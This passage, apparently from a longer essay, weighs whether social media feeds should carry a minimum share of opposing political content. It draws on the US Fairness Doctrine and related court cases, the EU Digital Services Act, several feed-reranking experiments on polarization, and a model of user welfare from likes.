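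Another objection is that a government that decides what mix of political news voters see has some control over what they read about the government. Supporters of a floor can answer that it would treat all parties alike and that an independent agency could enforce it. The United States tried something similar with broadcasting for almost forty years.

### The Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, set out the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. The doctrine required stations to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and to give their audiences a reasonable opportunity to hear contrasting views on them. Stations didn't have to give each view equal time, and they could balance one program with another.

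The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the policy in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast an attack by a conservative preacher, Billy James Hargis, on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC took his side. The Court reasoned that because radio frequencies were scarce and the government had to refuse licenses to many people who wanted to broadcast, it could require those who got one to share their frequencies. It also held that the rights of viewers and listeners mattered more than those of broadcasters. This reasoning is close to the argument about citizens, but it also relies on scarcity to explain why a station couldn't say only what it liked.

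Critics commonly argued that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was supposed to balance. A station that broadcast a program on abortion might have to give away airtime for replies and pay lawyers to handle complaints, while a station that played music avoided both. The doctrine also required stations to cover controversial issues, which should have prevented this, but the FCC almost never enforced that requirement. Platforms could similarly respond to a balance rule for feeds by hiding political news.

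In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage, and that there were now enough stations for audiences to find different views without it. Congress voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

The fairness doctrine had a mixed record. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it helped both activists fighting racist broadcasting and the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the Constitution. Both could count as successes, since a neutral rule should help whichever side a station leaves out. A more worrying problem is that people could use complaints to suppress programs they opposed. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, investigated the Red Lion case in the 1970s and reported that people working for the Democratic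 Party had organized complaints to make right-wing programs too costly for stations to carry. Although the rule treated both parties alike, the party with more lawyers and a better plan benefited more.

Nobody can tell from this history whether the doctrine made Americans less hostile to each other. Hostility between the parties has grown since 1987, but so have cable news and the internet.

### Stations, newspapers and feeds

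Five years after *Red Lion*, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down a similar rule for newspapers, a Florida law that entitled political candidates to a free reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The *Miami Herald* had refused to print replies from Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature whom it had opposed. The Court reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, so editors might avoid controversy, and that choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. The first reason would have counted just as well against the Fairness Doctrine, but the opinion didn't mention *Red Lion*.

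The legality of requiring mixed feeds in the United States therefore depends on whether a platform is more like a station or a newspaper. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) suggests it is more like a newspaper. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and ranks posts for a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere just because it would prefer a different balance of views. The majority didn't think it mattered whether people would mistake a stranger's post for the platform's own opinion, though defenders of such laws often argue that nobody does.

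The ruling doesn't cover feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and give them whatever they seem to want. The platform in the fair exposure model is of this kind, since it maximizes likes and has no content preferences of its own. Few real platforms work this way, because most also filter and demote posts under their own content rules.

The compelled-speech objection is that the state may not force anyone to carry views they would rather leave out, so it applies only to governments. A platform that chooses to mix its feeds is using the freedom that *Moody* describes.

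The European Union regulates recommendation systems but doesn't prescribe a mixture. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (2022), platforms must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, among other things, and list changes to recommendation systems as one way to reduce them. A feed without profiling isn't necessarily mixed, as Twitter's chronological feed showed.

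### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Both arguments depend on what a mixed feed does to people. It could change what they see, what they think about political issues, or how they feel about the other party, and a change in one doesn't have to change the others. Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarization. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

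The best-known warning is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). They surveyed 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and other groups on the other side. Republicans who got the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats showed no significant change. The effect was larger, 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the tweets, but there were only 53 of them. Bail and colleagues caution that political elites are more extreme than ordinary voters, and that seeing more politics of any kind might have had the same effect.

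Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, used news outlets instead. In early 2018, the experiment offered Facebook users subscriptions to four liberal or four conservative outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News. The outlets people were offered affected which news sites they visited and how hostile they felt toward the other side, but there was no sign that they changed people's political opinions. Levy (2024), in slides on the same experiment, reports that 37,494 people took part and 17,635 answered the follow-up survey. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered the other side's outlets than among those offered their own side's, and the estimated effect of actually subscribing was 0.96 degrees. The Journalist's Resource quotes Levy's explanation that people come to understand the other side better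 even if they completely disagree with it.

These two results conflict less than *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* suggests. The Twitter result is about opinions and the Facebook one is mainly about hostility, and someone can become surer of her views while disliking her opponents less. The material also differed, since a news report is usually less combative than a politician's tweet.

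From these results, Levy estimates that an evenly balanced feed would shrink the gap in feelings by 3.94 degrees. In the control group, 17% of the posts from partisan outlets came from the other side, and each extra percentage point reduced the gap by about 0.12 degrees. The estimate assumes that the effect stays the same up to 50% and that people who don't want such posts would react like those who accepted them. Of the people offered the other side's outlets, 52% subscribed to none. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," Levy told the American Economic Association, but a compulsory floor would impose these posts on people who don't want them.

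Nyhan and colleagues changed people's feeds without asking them to subscribe to anything. Working with Meta, they reduced what 23,377 consenting Facebook users saw from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 election. These are the average shares of what people saw:

| Source of content | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
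| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and the extremity of people's views. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This is strong evidence that showing people less content from their own side does not by itself make their views less polarized or extreme.

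It is weaker evidence about setting a minimum share for content from the other side. More than half of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, as one would expect from a rule that only caps content from one's own side. Most of the content wasn't political either, so much of what people saw from the other side may have been personal posts such as holiday photos. People also adjusted by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw and at a lower rate with posts from the other side.

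Later experiments focused more on the tone of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds were unchanged for the first three. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight warning signs, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw far fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them became 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

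The extra posts in the parallel experiment agreed with the reader's own politics. People felt colder toward their opponents after reading angry posts from their own side, and removing such posts made them feel warmer without showing them anything new from the other side. This matters for the case for mixing, although it isn't a test of mixing.

Stray and colleagues came closer to testing a floor. They changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election, comparing five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. One, Add News, inserted stories that matched each user's interests from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Another moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down.

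| Ranking | Hostility (standard deviations) | Self-reported experience of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | Worse, by 0.068 standard deviations |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042 | No significant drop |
| All five together | −0.027 | Worse, by 0.038 standard deviations |

For all five combined, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward the other side and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, although they had designed Add News to improve knowledge. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similarly small amounts.

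The results of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were nearly the opposite of Levy's. Switching on the algorithm moved users' views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index of political opinions. For example, users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. But the algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Feeds can evidently change opinions, at least on current events, so the fact that other experiments found no such changes doesn't prove that people won't change their minds.

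The experiments give only modest support to premise 4 of the argument about citizens. News from the other side's outlets reduced hostility a little in Levy's experiment, and varied news did so in Add News. The Facebook experiment found no effect, and the Twitter experiment found a harmful effect on one party's opinions. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers one possible explanation for these mixed results. In its simulated population, more exposure to opposing views brings people together if they tend to move toward what they read, and drives them apart if enough of them move away from it. If this is right, a platform would have to find out how its own users react before it could know whether a floor would help.

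### When a mixed feed leaves everyone worse off

People can also suffer from what they read, whatever it does to their attitudes. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* gives a formula for this. With the weights used in most of the paper's illustrations, a user's welfare from posts on a topic is

2 × (likes on the user's own post) + (total likes on posts the user agrees with, including their own) − (for each post the user disagrees with, its likes × its distance from the user's opinion).

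An opposing post therefore hurts the reader more when it is popular, because its likes show how many people are against them. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions −b and +b, a distance of 2b apart. The number b measures how intense the topic is, and is low for pizza toppings and high for abortion. Everyone posts honestly and likes exactly the posts they agree with. Twenty people see each post, and everyone sees twenty posts by others.

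In an even mix, ten of the twenty people who see a post agree with it, so it gets ten likes. Each user gets 20 points from the likes on their own post and 110 from the eleven posts they agree with (ten by others and their own). The ten opposing posts subtract 10 × 10 × 2b = 200b points. The total is 130 − 200b, where zero is the score with no social media on the topic.

| Feed | Welfare on a mild topic (b = 0.1) | Welfare on an intense topic (b = 1) |
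|---|---|---|
| Only one's own side | 460 | 460 |
| 25% from the other side | 255 | 120 |
| Even mix | 110 | −70 |

On the intense topic, the even mix leaves everyone in both camps worse off than if nobody had posted about it. This happens whenever b is above 0.65. A 25% floor is much less harmful, but it still leaves each user 340 points worse off than the sorted feed does.

In the paper's simulations, which compare posting with not posting, everyone can also lose on an intense topic when few people are neutral. If people chase likes, neutral users may start posting partisan opinions because those have a bigger audience. Once they all do this, no neutral posts are left. For some intensities, every user, including the partisans, then ends up worse off than if everyone had posted honestly.

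These results depend heavily on assuming that opinions never change and that nobody learns anything from an opponent. Disagreement can then only hurt, so the sorted feed does better on every topic. The model therefore can't refute the argument about citizens, but it shows how large the benefits of hearing both sides would have to be to outweigh the harm. Citizens have the strongest interest in each other's hearing both sides during elections, which is also when reading the other side is likely to be most unpleasant.

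### What could still justify a floor

These experiments give little support to the claim that mixing makes readers better informed. Stray and colleagues looked for an effect on knowledge of the news and didn't find one. Mill could reply that readers might well come to understand an opponent's case better without scoring any higher on a news quiz, which is plausible but hasn't yet been shown.

Varied news, or news from the other side's outlets, can make citizens slightly less hostile, at least among those who agree to receive it or to join an experiment. This is a decent reason to offer such news, and perhaps to include some by default, but a weak reason to require a minimum amount. Demoting toxic posts reduced hostility about as much without significantly worsening people's experience. Scholars also disagree about whether dislike of the other party does much damage to democracy.

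One advantage of mixing over demoting toxic posts is that readers can see it. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though some of their feelings about the other party were changing. Many people would object to a platform having the power to quietly adjust how its users feel about their opponents, even when the adjustment is well meant. Readers can at least argue with a published rule that a quarter of political news comes from the other side.

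Other reasons for showing people content from the other side don't depend on these experiments. The simplest is that some readers ask for it. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from the other side's outlets, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. People should get the posts they subscribe to, whether or not reading them does them any good.

A more ambitious reason is that people who help govern others owe them a hearing. A court lets a defendant speak even if the jury has probably made up its mind, without requiring evidence that speeches change verdicts. Similarly, if group B's votes will help decide what happens to group A, A's members can reasonably want B to have heard their case. This claim differs from a source's claim to an audience because it belongs to the people who will live under the result.

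But voters, unlike jurors, have no duty to hear the other side's case, and most people would resent a government that imposed one. The argument therefore supports putting the other side's case where readers will come across it, especially before an election, and leaving them free to scroll past. The sorted feed fails even this low standard because it never shows source a to members of group B.
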